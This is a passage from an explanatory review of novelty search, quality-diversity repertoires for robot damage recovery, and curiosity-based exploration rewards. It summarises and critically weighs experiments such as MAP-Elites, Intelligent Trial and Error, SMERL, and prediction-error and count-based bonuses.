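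These are impressive results for finding a way through a maze, but the maze never changed, so we can't tell from them how the robots would handle a surprise. Novelty search also doesn't reward improving a solution once it has found one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest passing its most promising robots to an ordinary search that rewards performance.

### From difference to evolvability

The proposed link to robustness is evolvability, the capacity to produce varied offspring. Suppose robots P and Q both reach a corner of the maze that no robot has reached before. Nearly every mutation of P's network produces a child that ends in the same corner, whereas Q's children end in several different rooms. P's children score poorly because they end up close together, while some of Q's score well and become parents. After many generations, most of the population descends from lineages like Q's. If a passage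 then closes, such a lineage is more likely to include a robot that finds another way.

Rewarding a fixed goal tends to have the opposite effect. Once a robot performs well, a child that behaves differently is usually worse, so the search favours parents whose children resemble them. In *On The Critical Role Of Divergent Selection In Evolvability*, Lehman, Wilder and Stanley (2016) argue that selecting for difference is fundamentally connected to evolvability, and that typical goal-oriented selection lacks this connection.

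Even if this is right, the benefit is that a lineage of robots can adapt, not that a single robot can generalise zero-shot, because someone has to breed and test new robots after the passage closes.

In an early test, Lehman and Stanley (2011, *Improving Evolvability Through Novelty Search And Self-Adaptation*) found that novelty search produced more evolvable robots than goal-oriented search in a maze, but not in a simulation of two-legged walking. Walking is fragile because it depends on delicate balance. Letting each robot's genome influence its own mutations increased evolvability under novelty search in fragile tasks and decreased it under goal-oriented search.

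Evolvability can also appear to rise without a novelty score. *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (Lehman and Stanley, 2013) divided a maze into a grid of 400 squares and measured a robot's evolvability by how many different squares its mutated copies ended in. When the population drifted at random, its average evolvability stayed flat. But the more evolvable robots spread further from the starting square, so the average per square rose, and an observer who sampled squares would have wrongly concluded that the population was becoming more evolvable.

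The researchers then limited how many robots each square could hold and let the population grow. Average evolvability in the population rose, although survival within a square was still random. The more evolvable lineages tended to reach empty squares, where they had room to multiply. This supports the idea that spreading into new ways of life can favour adaptable lineages. The effect relies on empty squares, so Lehman and Stanley expect no such increase in a world that starts out full.

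### What happens when the maze is full

Robots evolved by novelty search soon run out of new places to visit in a maze. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) asked whether the search still favours evolvable robots after that. The answer wasn't obvious, because Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) had shown that novelty search tends toward sampling the behaviour space evenly, and it is unclear what is left to reward once the robots have been everywhere.

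To measure evolvability, the 2020 study made 5,000 mutated copies of a robot and recorded where each one ended on a grid of 2,500 squares. It used two measures:

- Reachability is the number of squares that at least one copy reached, divided by the total number of squares.
- Uniformity is 1 − JSD(P, Q). P is the actual distribution of copies over the squares they reached, Q is a perfectly even distribution over the same squares, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the two match.

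If the copies reach 500 squares, reachability is 0.2 no matter how many land in each. Uniformity is 1 if ten copies land in each of those squares, but much lower if 4,501 land in one square and one lands in each of the other 499.

Doncieux and colleagues ran 1,000 generations in the same hard maze and in a simulation of a robot arm pushing a ball. Novelty search kept both measures higher than rewarding a goal or choosing parents at random did. It also beat a rule that rewarded robots for going beyond the outer edge of the explored region. Under that rule, evolvability dropped once the robots reached the boundary, because they could best keep scoring by having children that stayed there.

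Their explanation is that novelty search never lets the population settle. As robots crowd into one region, its novelty falls relative to regions they visited longer ago, so the search sends them back to those regions. The survivors are therefore robots that landed far from their parents. Consistent with this, robots under novelty search stayed in the population only briefly, and the distance between parents and children remained high long after the robots had covered the maze.

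To test the cause directly, the researchers then ran novelty search for a while, replaced the population with random robots, and continued. Evolvability dropped and then recovered quickly. When they also froze the set of past behaviours used to calculate novelty, evolvability stayed low. So rewarding robots for being different raises evolvability only if the set of behaviours they are compared with keeps changing as the robots do.

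Other researchers have found the opposite, that novelty search yields less evolvable robots than rewarding a goal. One such study, by Shorten and Nitschke in 2014, used mazes with narrow corridors. Doncieux and colleagues point out that its population had only 25 robots, and suggest that most of the children may have crashed near the start. They also suggest that a robot that walks well can survive long enough under goal-oriented selection to produce good children, but may disappear before it does so under novelty search. Quality-diversity methods, which keep the best example of each kind of behaviour, might avoid this. These explanations are plausible, but Doncieux and colleagues did not rerun the experiments to check them.

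*On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) raises the concern that novelty search could reduce diversity in the long run, because it greedily picks the most unusual robots in each generation and ignores their other qualities, including evolvability.

### Selecting for evolvability directly

If evolvability is the benefit of seeking novelty, one could select for it directly. *Evolvability Search* (Mengistu, Lehman and Clune, 2016) did this by making 200 mutated copies of each robot and scoring the robot by how many distinct behaviours the copies showed. The method solved the hard maze in 49 of 50 runs, compared with 50 for novelty search and three for rewarding closeness to the exit. It also produced the most evolvable robots. Novelty search came second, and running it for 5,000 generations did not appear to close the gap.

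The study then tested 200 mutated copies of the most evolvable robot from each run in a maze more than twice as wide, with no further evolution. Copies from evolvability search explored more of the new maze than copies from either of the other two methods. This is better evidence than a count made in the original maze, because the robots had never been in the new one. It also suggests that novelty search can produce some of the evolvability that direct selection does with far less computation, because it doesn't require testing 200 copies of every robot.

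In two-legged walking, however, novelty search produced the robots that walked furthest, even though evolvability search produced more evolvable ones. So more variety among the children doesn't guarantee a better solution.

It doesn't guarantee adaptation either. Doncieux and colleagues say they assume that a system that generates more variation is more likely to adapt when conditions change. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) examined adaptation itself, using small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Some lineages evolved genomes in which mutations tended to produce useful changes, which helped them adapt quickly to environments their ancestors had already met. In entirely new environments, a higher mutation rate helped instead.

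The more sophisticated form of evolvability seems to store experience of past changes, so it may help least with unknown unknowns, which are unlike any of those changes. A high mutation rate doesn't depend on such experience, but most mutations are harmful, so it suits a population that can withstand many failures. The programs did not evolve under novelty search, though, so someone would have to repeat the test with robots that did.

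### Cleaner networks

Counting behaviours treats every difference as equally useful. A lineage would adapt faster if a mutation changed one meaningful aspect of behaviour, such as how widely a robot turns at corners, and left the rest intact. Whether mutations do this depends on the network's internal organisation.

*On the benefits of divergent search for evolved representations* reviews experiments suggesting that novelty search improves this organisation, partly because it often finds more compact networks. In the easier of the two original mazes, for example, successful networks averaged about 25 connections with novelty search and about 67 with the closeness reward.

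Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley developed a broader hypothesis in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures without a target image by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. A small neural network draws each picture by calculating each point's colour from its coordinates. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the standard training method, to make other networks reproduce some of these pictures, then drew an image of what each neuron computed.

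The two kinds of network produced almost the same pictures in very different ways. Changing a single connection in a Picbreeder network that drew a skull could open or close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained copy distorted the skull in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the disorder in the trained networks "fractured entangled representation", and suspect it also limits how well large models generalise and keep learning.

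The pictures are striking, and the hypothesis would explain how open-ended search could make later adaptation easier. But the evidence covers only a few small networks, each of which draws one image. Training on billions of varied examples puts pressure on a model to reuse its internal parts in a way that training on a single picture of a skull does not. The comparison also didn't test whether any network could recover from an unexpected change, and it varied several things at once. Picbreeder's networks grew gradually from simple ones, and people with an eye for symmetry chose the parents, whereas the copies had a fixed target and a different learning method. Evolving growing networks toward a fixed picture would help to separate these causes.

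### Skills that transfer to a new maze

*Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration* (Velez and Clune, 2014) tests whether robots produced by novelty search learn general skills. Critics had argued that novelty search is just random or exhaustive search. If so, a robot that has solved one maze should do no better in another maze than an untrained robot.

Velez and Clune took 50 robots that novelty search had evolved in the hard maze and moved them to a larger one. The new layout ensured that a robot repeating its old path would hit a wall almost immediately. Without further evolution, the transferred robots explored significantly more of the new maze than robots with random networks. Random networks as large as the evolved ones did little better than small ones, so the advantage didn't come from having more neurons. When evolution resumed in the new maze, lineages that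 began with the transferred robots reached 10 of 14 test locations significantly faster than those that began with simple random networks.

The most informative comparison was with robots that had evolved in the hard maze under a reward for getting close to the exit. They explored the new maze about as well as the robots from novelty search, and the two groups' descendants did not differ significantly in how quickly they found the 14 locations. Novelty search evidently builds real skills, which answers the critics, but the result counts against the idea that seeking novelty produces more transferable skills than pursuing a goal. The skill that mattered seems to have been steering around walls, which either kind of selection could teach.

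Novelty search did succeed more often. Velez and Clune needed 306 runs with the closeness reward to get 50 robots that solved the hard maze, but only 50 with novelty search. Novelty search may be the more reliable way to get a competent robot when a task is deceptive.

### Exploring within one lifetime

A varied population is not necessarily made up of versatile individuals. Suppose one delivery robot can cross bridges, another can use lifts and a third can open gates. The fleet has all three skills, but only the third robot can get through a gate on its own.

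In *Curiosity Search*, Stanton and Clune (2016) argue that novelty search encourages this kind of specialisation, because a robot only has to differ from the others. Their alternative compares each robot with its own past. They divided mazes into squares and scored a robot by how many different squares it entered during its life, even if thousands of other robots had already entered them. Coloured doors blocked parts of the mazes, and each colour required a separate output in the robot's network, which stood in for a separate skill.

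Standard novelty search produced specialists, while curiosity search produced robots that each explored widely. *Curiosity Search* reports that, in a cross-shaped maze, the population as a whole covered the maze under every method, so looking only at the population would have hidden this difference. When Stanton and Clune changed the novelty score to account for variety within a robot's lifetime, novelty search performed almost as well as curiosity search. Combining the two worked better than either alone.

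This method comes closer than the others in this section to the behaviour of a curious animal, but only partly resembles it. The robots could not learn during their lives. They inherited a habit of following a built-in compass that pointed toward the nearest unexplored area. Agents with curiosity rewards, by contrast, change their policies as they explore. Stanton and Clune reasonably expect a robot with several skills to have more options after a surprise, but a score for squares visited doesn't measure how the robot would use them.

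### Creatures in a cellular automaton

Some newer work applies the search for diversity to the rules of a simulated world. Lenia is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update their values by the same local rule. Under some rules, a patch of active cells holds together and glides across the grid like a simple creature. The patch has no separate body or brain, and an obstacle can destroy it.

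*Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for rules that produce sturdy creatures. The program repeatedly picks a target position on the grid, then adjusts the rule and the starting pattern until a creature ends up there despite obstacles in the way. The behaviour descriptor is the creature's final position, much as in the mazes. But the program is more directed than novelty search, because it works towards specific targets and uses gradient descent to reach them.

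The resulting creatures could move around obstacles and hold together, whereas creatures that people had found by hand often died when they hit obstacles. The search included obstacles, so the creatures had been trained to survive them. But they also withstood changes of scale, random interference with the updates and collisions with other creatures, none of which they had met during the search.

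This is one of the better examples of an unplanned ability, but diversity may not be the cause. The program combined varied goals, steadily harder challenges and practice with random obstacles. A creature that can repair damage from an obstacle may be able to repair other damage for the same reason. Isolating the effect of diversity would require a comparison with a search that had a single fixed goal but the same obstacles and amount of computation.

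The same issue arises with CARL, an agent that Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Artificial Experimentalist*. CARL acts on a running Lenia world. It picks a goal, such as making a creature move in a certain direction, and learns where to add or remove a little activity to reach it. It found stable creatures under many different rules more often than simple hand-written strategies did, and it could steer existing creatures with few interventions. Trained agents also worked immediately under rules they hadn't seen.

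That is zero-shot generalisation to changed laws of motion, which is harder than adapting to a new floor plan. But CARL had practised with a wide range of rules, goals and starting states, and the new rules still belonged to Lenia. CARL was also trained by reinforcement learning on goals it set itself, not by selection for being different. Its success is at least as much evidence for varied training as for novelty seeking.

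### Who decides what counts as different

All of these methods depend on somebody's choice of descriptor. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of a maze robot whose descriptor is the direction it faces at the end. The robot could produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot, so the search would never explore the maze. They say more varied behaviours help with adaptation only if the descriptor captures the kind of variation the new situation requires.

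Selecting for novelty is meant to prepare agents for events nobody listed, but the designer still has to guess which differences in behaviour will matter. Suppose the descriptor records only where each delivery robot ends up. The search will produce robots that reach many places, which is useful when a bridge closes. But it won't reward a robot for being able to operate a locker, because the descriptor doesn't record that ability.

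Recording more about each robot to remedy this can make the search hopelessly large. With 20 possible values for each number, a descriptor of two numbers allows 400 combinations, and one of ten numbers allows about 10 trillion. Almost anything a robot does is then new, so novelty stops being a useful guide. Velez and Clune reply that designers deliberately keep the descriptor small, and that most mutations don't produce interesting new behaviour in a small space. That is a good defence of novelty search as a way to solve mazes, but it also implies that the method works partly because a person has narrowed down what to look for.

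Novelty search can work even with a large descriptor. In the walking task, Mengistu and colleagues recorded a robot's position on the ground once a second for 15 seconds, which gives 30 numbers, and novelty search produced the best walkers. A robot that falls over can trace only a few short paths, so its body and the laws of physics rule out most combinations of those numbers. The danger is greatest when agents can easily differ in many meaningless ways.

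The definition of "different" matters too. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) used the trend in earlier generations of robots to predict where the next generation would end up, and rewarded robots for departing from the prediction. A robot could therefore score well by returning to a place that the population seemed to have abandoned. Across 60 computer-generated mazes, surprise search solved the task more often than novelty search, and faster on average.

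Those experiments also used mazes, as most of this research does. Experiments rarely move agents to a different kind of world, partly because it is difficult to choose a fair test. Doncieux and colleagues observe that a change that is too easy may require no adaptation, while one that is too hard may be beyond any of the robots, so they measured variety instead. As a result, there is good evidence that novelty search makes lineages more varied in a maze, but very little on how those lineages would cope with a change such as a broken wheel.

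## Keeping a repertoire of behaviours for recovery from damage

Researchers have tested walking robots with broken legs much more thoroughly than wheeled robots with broken wheels. In the experiments with broken legs, the robot has a stored repertoire of different ways to walk and searches it for one that still works. The repertoire comes from quality-diversity, a family of methods that collect many different behaviours and keep the best example of each. Novelty search might keep a clumsy hop because it is new, while a quality-diversity method would keep it only until it found a better hop.

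### Filling a map with the best of each kind

MAP-Elites, a simple and widely used quality-diversity method, arranges the repertoire as a grid. As Mouret and Clune (2015) explain in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, the designer chooses a performance measure, such as speed, and a behaviour descriptor. For a six-legged robot, the descriptor might be six numbers, each giving the share of time that one leg touches the ground. The program rounds each number to one of a few values, which divides the descriptor space into cells. It then works as follows:

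1. Generate some controllers at random, where a controller is the list of settings that drives the motors. Simulate each one and put it in the cell that matches its behaviour. If two land in the same cell, keep the faster.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its controller and make random changes to the copy.
3. Simulate the copy to find its speed and its cell.
4. If that cell is empty, or the copy is faster than the occupant, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
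5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose a six-legged robot has a gait that uses all its legs equally and walks at 0.30 metres per second. A changed copy of that gait barely uses the front left leg and walks at only 0.12 metres per second, so it is useful only if that leg breaks. A search for the fastest gait would discard the copy, but MAP-Elites keeps it if its cell is empty, and may later replace it with a faster gait that also barely uses that leg.

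A copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, so a good gait of one kind can lead to a good gait of another. Mouret and Clune cite evidence that this works better than a separate search for each cell. Some cells stay empty, either because no controller could produce the behaviour they represent or because the search failed to find one that does.

### Three trials after an injury

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) added a way to search the map after damage in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, which *Nature* published in 2015. Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, treats the simulated speeds in the map as predictions that may be wrong. The robot tests the most promising gait, measures its speed, and corrects the predictions for that gait and for similar ones. To do this it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates unknown values from nearby known ones and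 gives the uncertainty of each estimate. After t tests, the predicted speed of a gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₜeₜ

P(x) is the speed of gait x in the map. The error e₁ is the measured speed of the first tested gait minus its speed in the map. The weight w₁ depends mainly on how close x is to that gait in the descriptor space. The robot next tests the gait with the highest sum of predicted speed μ(x) and a small bonus for uncertainty. It stops when its best measured speed is at least 90 percent of the highest speed it predicts for any gait.

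Suppose a map holds five gaits, and the robot loses a leg that gaits A and B both rely on. To keep the sums simple, we assume that an error in the prediction for A changes the prediction for B by 80 percent as much, that an error in the prediction for C changes the prediction for D by 50 percent as much, and that no other gaits affect each other. We also ignore the uncertainty bonus. Speeds are in metres per second.

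| Gait | In the map | After trial 1 | After trial 2 | After trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 (measured) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.20 (measured) | 0.20 |
| D | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 (measured) |

The robot tries A first and falls short by 0.35, so the prediction for B drops by 0.28. It then tries C, which now looks best, but falls short by 0.16, and the prediction for D drops by 0.08. The robot can't stop yet, because 90 percent of the 0.30 predicted for E is 0.27, more than the 0.20 it has achieved. It tries E and walks at 0.28, which is better than any remaining prediction. The robot has recovered without testing B or D or finding out which leg was missing.

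### The six-legged robot

The robot had 18 motors, and 36 settings determined its gait. Each of the six leg-contact numbers could take five values, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 of them by simulating 40 million gaits, which took two weeks on one computer. Each simulated gait lasted five seconds. Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* that a physical robot would have had to walk for 6.3 years to try them all.

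Cully and colleagues built eight maps in this way. They then ran five tests with each map in each of six conditions, 240 tests in all. For reference, they also tried a standard hand-designed gait, in which the robot always stands on one set of three legs while it swings the other set forward. On the intact robot, this gait reached 0.24 metres per second, while the gaits from the map reached a median of 0.32. The other five conditions gave these speeds:

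| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Median after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, recovery took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. The middle 90 percent of runs took between 24 and 134 seconds. Only two of the 240 tests reached the 20-trial limit without meeting the stopping rule.

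Cully and colleagues compared their method with five variants in simulation, because months of such tests would have worn out the robot. They removed each leg in turn and allowed 17 trials. The full method reached 0.26 metres per second. Picking gaits at random from the map reached 0.21, and the same kind of statistical search without the map's predictions reached 0.20. A policy gradient search, which makes small adjustments to a starting gait, reached 0.13 within the map. Without a map, the statistical search and the policy gradient search had to search the 36 settings directly, and reached 0.04 and 0.02. Neither got above 0.08 even after 150 trials.

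The random picks did surprisingly well, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the varied stock of good gaits. But the searches without a map also lacked the 40 million simulated gaits used to build it. The comparison therefore shows that preparation helps, but not that collecting varied gaits is the best way to prepare. A stronger test would compare the map with a single policy trained with random damage for the same 40 million simulations.

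One comparison gave MAP-Elites and random sampling the same amount of simulation, 20 million gaits each. MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 cells of its map with gaits averaging 0.22 metres per second, while random sampling filled about 8,600 with gaits averaging 0.06. Varied experience alone evidently doesn't produce a good repertoire. However, the experiment didn't test how well a damaged robot recovered using these maps.

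### Damage that nobody simulated

This is the cleanest physical evidence that varied behaviour prepares an agent for unforeseen events. The simulations used to build the maps included only an intact robot on flat ground. The real robot received no information about what had broken, and it used the same maps whether legs were shortened, unpowered or missing. If the maps had included gaits for each kind of damage, success would have shown only that the robot could handle known risks.

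The choice of descriptor mattered less than one might expect. The researchers knew they were going to damage legs, and they chose a descriptor that records how much the robot uses each leg, which seems almost designed to find a gait that spares the broken one. But the real robot also recovered with a descriptor based on how its body tilts. In simulation, the results were similar even with six measurements picked at random from a list of 63, although people had chosen all 63 to describe walking.

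The maps also helped when the terrain changed. In simulation, robots with a missing leg used maps made on flat ground to find gaits faster than 0.2 metres per second on slopes of up to 10 degrees, in fewer than 15 tests. On steeper slopes, they did worse and needed more tests.

Almost all the novelty seeking took place before the robot was damaged. While building the map, the algorithm kept any gait that reached an empty cell, however slow it was. After the damage, the robot mostly tried gaits it expected to work. Cully and colleagues set the bonus for uncertainty low because the search in simulation had already done most of the exploring. The experiment therefore supports exploring safely in advance, which is different from seeking novelty just after conditions have changed.

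### Layered repertoires

A robot crossing a room must be able to turn and move sideways, and it needs backup ways of doing each. A single map of all these skills quickly becomes unwieldy. Allard and colleagues tried a map that recorded where the robot ended up and which legs it used, and the map had 640,000 cells.

Their alternative, Hierarchical Trial and Error, has three layers. The bottom layer moves a single leg for one second, the middle layer combines six leg movements into one second of walking, and the top layer chains three of those seconds. If a leg breaks, the robot can keep the same plan in the top layer, such as moving forward and to the left, while the middle layer switches to movements that use the legs differently.

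Allard and colleagues tested this in a maze, both in simulation and with a physical six-legged robot with one leg removed. In the hardest scenarios, the layered method needed 20 percent fewer actions than the best competing method in simulation and 43 percent fewer in the physical world. It also had 78 percent fewer complete failures.

One of the methods compared, APROL, had 21 repertoires from simulations in which one or two legs were already damaged. The layered repertoire came from an intact robot, yet it did better in the simulated maze. This doesn't show that preparing for damage was useless, because the layered method also gave the robot more ways to carry out each movement, which may explain the better result.

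### Several solutions to one task

A similar idea works for neural-network policies, which can react to what they observe at each step. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train an agent to keep several solutions to a task, so it can switch when its usual one fails.

Their method, SMERL, trains five policies in one unchanging environment. A second network observes the states an agent visits and guesses which of the five policies is in control. The reward at each step is

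r + α [log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

Here r is the ordinary reward, α sets the size of the bonus, q(z|s) is the probability the second network assigns to the correct policy z, and p(z) is the probability of picking that policy by chance, here 0.2. If the network assigns the correct policy a probability of 0.9, the term in brackets is log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5. If it assigns 0.2, the same as chance, the term is zero. A policy gets the bonus only when its total ordinary reward is within a set distance ε of the best known, so a policy that behaves unusually but performs poorly gets no bonus.

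Kumar and colleagues tested the policies on three simulated walking and running robots. They put an obstacle in the way, pushed a joint, or temporarily switched off some motors. Each policy got one attempt in the changed world, and the robot then used whichever had done best. SMERL was at least as robust as five policies trained without the bonus. This comparison is fairer than most because both methods had the same number of policies and attempts, but the averages come from only three training runs.

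The results for one of the robots show why spare policies help. Scores closer to zero are better. Before a strong push, policy 5 was the best of the five with −72, while policy 1 scored −86. After the push, policy 5 fell to −424, the second worst score, while policy 1 fell only to −223.

Kumar and colleagues also define which changes the method should cover. The best policy for the new world must have earned a reward within ε of the best possible in the old world, and it must behave the same way in both. A closed bridge meets this condition if the delivery robot knows another route that is nearly as short, but a switch to shared lockers doesn't, because carrying parcels to a locker would have earned no reward in the old world. In most of the tests, every method failed under the largest changes.

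### Mixed results in 2025 and 2026

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) report in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* that a four-legged robot learned a repertoire from five hours of physical practice, without an engineer's simulator. Their system, URSA, learns a world model that predicts the results of actions, and uses those predictions for further practice. It can also learn its own descriptor from data such as joint angles.

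URSA beat its rivals in five of nine simulated damage scenarios and three of five real ones. When whole legs failed in simulation, a rival with only eight policies, all close to the best possible, outperformed it. Grillotti and colleagues say this is partly because one network produces all of URSA's skills, so some of them rely on the same legs and fail together. A large repertoire can therefore contain less useful variety than its size suggests. *AutoQD* (2025), which tested diverse policies on simulated robots with altered body mass, argues that many policies in a diverse collection will naturally fail after a large change, but that it only matters that a few still work.

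A small, narrow collection may not contain any behaviours that still work after damage. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, gave a simulated six-legged robot 24 gaits, all variations on the best one for an intact body. Judging from the differences Kim reports, a robot that searched these gaits with a method modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error ended with a slightly worse gait on average than one that kept its old gait. This doesn't refute the original 2015 result, which used maps of about 13,000 gaits, and Kim doesn't present the search as a faithful reproduction.

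Kim's own method did better than both. It predicts how well a gait will keep working over time, because one that works for a second may soon fail. But it learned to make those predictions from simulations of the same three kinds of damage, applied to different legs, so its success doesn't show that it can handle kinds of damage it wasn't trained on.

Other results suggest that some robots may not need a repertoire. In *Nine Trials to Recover*, Zhang (2026) disabled a fifth of the actuators in simulated soft robots and allowed nine trials to recover. The search started from the gait each robot had used before the damage and adjusted only the timing of its actuators. It improved 69 of 75 robots, even under the worse of two damage patterns for each. Among the robots that the damage had slowed, it recovered about two thirds of the total lost reward.

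This makes the 2015 failure of the searches without a repertoire less conclusive, because the statistical search started from random settings rather than a gait that had recently worked. But Zhang compared search methods only with one another, not with a repertoire. A repertoire might have helped the robot recover more, particularly from damage that requires a very different way of moving.

### What recovery by trial requires

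At a minimum, recovery requires a behaviour in the repertoire, or close to one in it, that still works. Cully and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. They damaged its eight joints in 14 ways. The arm always succeeded in 12 of these conditions, but only 60 and 80 percent of the time in the other two, where the solutions it needed were outside the repertoire. The descriptor recorded only where the gripper ended up, so the repertoire kept just one way of reaching each place.

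*A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) adds that the map of 13,000 gaits suits only one robot, so a new design needs a new map. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) describes an agent that keeps building its repertoire during use and files its policies by the physical conditions it detects. This should help more when earlier conditions return than when conditions are entirely new.

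Failed trials must also do little harm and leave the robot able to try again. A walking robot can fail seven times on a laboratory floor and succeed on the eighth attempt, but a delivery robot may get only one attempt at crossing a damaged bridge. Even URSA relied on a hand-written definition of safe postures, and a person had to bring the robot back when it left the test area. Software can sometimes undo a failure. *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that chooses among stored planning strategies. When it gets stuck, it returns to its last recoverable checkpoint and tries a different kind of strategy. This extends the use of a repertoire beyond walking, but only where such a checkpoint exists.

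The method also needs quick feedback on each trial. Cully and colleagues' robot could measure its progress with a camera after five seconds, whereas the effects of a bad business decision may take months to appear. The search begins only after performance drops by an amount the user has set, so the robot would miss a shortcut such as a newly unlocked door.

Six numbers can describe a walk well enough to organise a useful map, but it is much harder to list the ways solutions to an open-ended task might differ. Experts usually write the descriptors, the performance measure and the test of success by hand. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, 2026), a language model instead proposes them from a description of the task. This saves expert work, but the model's proposals are still guesses, as a human designer's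 would be.

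## Curiosity as a reward

The damaged robots in these experiments drew on variety that a search had collected in advance, and a designer had chosen the descriptor that defined it. A curiosity reward needs no descriptor. What counts as unfamiliar depends on the agent's own record of what it has met, or on its own failed predictions. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, give the general form of the reward at each step:

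r = e + β i

Here e is the ordinary reward from the environment, i is the curiosity reward, and β sets how much curiosity counts. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers, and β is 0.1. If i is 1 in a street the robot has never seen, turning into that street earns it 0.1. If β is too high, the robot earns more reward by exploring new streets than by delivering parcels.

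### Four ways to calculate it

The simplest curiosity reward depends on how often the robot has visited a state. On the Nth visit, the reward is 1/√N, which is 1 at the first visit and 0.1 at the hundredth. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a program has to estimate the count. It keeps a statistical model of the images so far and measures how much the probability of an image rises after the model is trained on it once more. If the probability goes from ρ to ρ′, the estimated count is ρ/(ρ′ − ρ). A rise from 0.010 to 0.011 gives a count of 10 and a reward of about 0.32.

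Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, reward prediction error instead. One network turns each observation s into a short list of features φ(s). Another predicts the features of the next observation, s′, from the current features and the robot's action. The reward is

i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η is a scaling factor. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.5) and the outcome is (0.6, 0.8), the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is 0.125. As the robot gets to know a street, its predictions improve and the reward there shrinks.

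Random network distillation, or RND, doesn't predict the future at all. It uses a network f with random weights that never change, and trains a second network f̂ to copy the output of f on the observations the agent meets:

i = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The copy is accurate for familiar observations, which gave it plenty of practice, and poor for unfamiliar ones.

Disagreement uses several predictors of what will follow from an action, and rewards the agent when they differ. With K predictors, the reward is the variance of their predictions:

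i = (1/K) [‖f₁ − f̄‖² + ‖f₂ − f̄‖² + … + ‖f_K − f̄‖²]

where f̄ is the average prediction. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, use five predictors, each trained on a different sample of the agent's experience. Where data are plentiful, the predictors converge on the same answer and the reward disappears.

### The noisy television

A robot rewarded for prediction error will keep watching a television showing static, because no network can predict the next frame and the error stays high. Pathak and colleagues take this example from Jürgen Schmidhuber and add a more natural one, leaves moving in a breeze. Rewards based on visit counts have the same weakness, because every frame of static is new.

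Disagreement among predictors avoids the trap because it measures what the robot could still learn, while prediction error also includes randomness that nobody could predict. Suppose a dot on the screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random, with equal probability. Early on, five predictors might give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which have a variance of 0.08. After enough data, all five give about 0.5 and the variance is close to zero. But the squared prediction error stays at 0.25, because the outcome is always half a unit from the best possible prediction.

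The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), by Pathak and colleagues, keeps prediction error as the reward but changes the features. They train the feature network to infer which action the robot took between two observations. Moving leaves don't help with this task, so training doesn't push the network to represent them, and the robot stops earning a reward for watching them.

The remedy can fail if the robot holds the remote control, because the picture on the screen then reveals its action and the features may include the static again. Pathak and colleagues also want the features to cover things that affect the robot but that it can't control, such as another driver's car. But an approaching car may reveal little about what the robot just did, so the training doesn't guarantee that the features will include it.

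RND avoids part of the problem because its target depends only on the current observation, not an unpredictable next one. But a screen that keeps showing new pictures still produces unfamiliar observations, so the reward may take a long time to fade. Another option is to reward learning progress, the amount by which predictions improve, since predictions of static can't improve. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure learning progress. Keller and colleagues include a later method that compares the predictor with a slowly updated copy of itself.

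### Better exploration in Atari, or better learners?

If exploration prepares an agent for surprises, a curiosity reward should at least make it explore better. The standard evidence came from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To leave the first room, a player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to a door. An agent pressing buttons at random almost never gets out. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with a count-based reward saw 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level after 50 million frames, while the same agent without the reward saw two.

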